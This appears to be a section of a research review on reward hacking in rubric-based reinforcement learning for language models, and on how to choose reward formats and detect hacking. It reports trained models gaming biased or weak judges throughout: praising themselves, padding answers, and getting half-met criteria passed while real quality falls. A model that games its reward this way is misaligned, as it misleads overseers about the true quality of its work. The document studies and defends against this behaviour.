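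Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether training on a judge with a known bias leads to reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without improving its work. They trained Qwen3-4B on a judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praising itself or using certain words. They tested four features on two datasets. In six of the eight cases, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the judge's original score levelled off or fell while the total reward rose.

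Rewarding self-praise could severely damage a model's performance. Training without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The bonus was large, since the researchers counted an original score above 0.5 as a success. The experiment therefore doesn't show how quickly a model would learn to exploit a weaker, natural bias.

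Hacking began between step 68 and step 478. It generally began sooner when answers with the feature were also more likely to be good, because training for quality then made the feature more common too. In the two cases without hacking, the model rarely produced the feature in the first place. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model would have found the bonus in those cases too with longer training.

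A benchmark that compares answers could miss the harm done by rewarding self-praise. On the instruction-following dataset, the model scored 33.3 on a strict instruction-following test when trained without a bonus and 23.7 when trained with the bonus for self-praise. But its score on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares answers, rose from 8.5 to 10.5 with the bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge favored the same features the model had learned to produce.

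Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found reward hacking without adding a bias. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on yes-or-no rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and checked its verdicts against GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed about 10% of the medical criteria, based on the majority verdict of the other three models. Among the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly passed at each checkpoint, the share that all three models rejected rose from 39% at the start of training to 65% by the end.

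A mistaken pass can make a criterion newly passed, so errors will be more common among newly passed criteria than among all criteria. The increase from 39% to 65% is therefore the better sign of hacking. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, the error rate stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

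Many of the mistakes came from criteria with several parts. In about a third of cases, a criterion required two things and the judge passed an answer that had only one. A yes-or-no verdict doesn't allow partial credit, which may encourage this error, but the researchers didn't test other formats.

A strong judge didn't solve the whole problem. On medical prompts, the three checking models preferred the trained model's answers 85.8% of the time when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the starting model's answers 78.4% of the time. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, so the model could raise its score more by adding material than by avoiding errors. Its answers became much longer, so a bias towards length can't explain why the checking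 models preferred the starting model's shorter answers when they didn't use the rubric.

These experiments show that models exploit biased rewards, but they don't show which format is the most vulnerable. Tripathi and colleagues' distractors flipped comparisons far more often than verdicts from separate scores, which suggests that comparisons give a text model more to exploit. In *Pref-GRPO*, however, separate scores led to worse hacking. The two studies used different tasks and judges. A direct test would train models on rewards in both formats from the same judge and have people rate the results. Gondara and colleagues' results don't settle the question either, because their fine-tuned models learned from answers that a judge had selected once and so had no chance to adapt to the judge.

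### Choosing a format for training

Scoring each answer separately against a rubric is a sensible starting point, because it takes one call per answer and Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics helped regardless of the judge's size. Before training, a developer can have the starting model write several answers to each of a few hundred prompts, then have people choose the better answer in some of the pairs. If the judge often gives both answers the same score or scores the worse one higher, pairwise comparisons may be worth the extra calls. Testing the judge on answers to different prompts would be misleading, because GRPO uses only the score differences among answers to the same prompt.

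Expected scores avoid most ties if the judge's probabilities are available and reliable. They also make tiny gaps more common, so the developer needs a way to ignore gaps that are probably noise. One option is to set a minimum for the standard deviation. With a minimum of 5, scores of 84, 85, 85 and 86 give advantages of −0.2, 0, 0 and 0.2, while the advantages for scores of 20, 50, 50 and 80 don't change. To choose the minimum, the developer can score the same answers using several wordings of the prompt and see how much the scores vary. This remedy follows from the formula, but its effect on a trained model would need testing.

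If the developer uses comparisons and the budget allows judging each pair in only one order, each answer should come first in about half of its comparisons. If the budget allows both orders, a pair whose winner changes with the order can count as half a win for each answer.

Ties matter more in training than on a leaderboard. Comparing four answers in pairs takes six comparisons, and six wins can't be divided equally among four answers. If the judge must always pick a winner, even four identical answers will get unequal rewards, and those rewards will change the model. If every pair is a tie, all the win rates are 0.5 and the model doesn't change.

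A rubric for training should split criteria that have several parts, so that an answer can't earn full credit for half the work. It should probably also penalise errors and padding, though the evidence for penalties is mixed. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, removing the items that described common mistakes left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%, perhaps because those items, which a language model had written, didn't cover the mistakes that mattered.

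The reward alone can't show whether training is working. With win rates, the group average is always 0.5, however good the answers become. With scores, the average may rise because the answers are better or because the model has learned what the judge scores highly. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks the model every 20 steps with a stronger judge from a different model family, on prompts unlike those used in training. The warning sign is a growing gap between the two judges' scores, since a constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter.

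Mahmoud and colleagues offer a check that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the prompt, have the model write answers, and measure how likely the same model is to write those answers without the rubric. As the model learns what the rubric asks for, that probability moves closer to the probability with the rubric. During training, this measure closely followed the checking models' scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and stopped improving at about the same time as they did. It can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because it uses answers written with the rubric as the target.

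Two judges can also share a bias, in which case both scores rise while the answers get worse. To catch this, a developer can regularly have people compare the current model's answers with the starting model's, without showing them the rubric or the rewards. With 200 pairs, the win rate has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious decline. If the reward is still rising but the win rate has clearly fallen since an earlier check, the developer should return to the model from that check and correct the judge or the rubric before training further.
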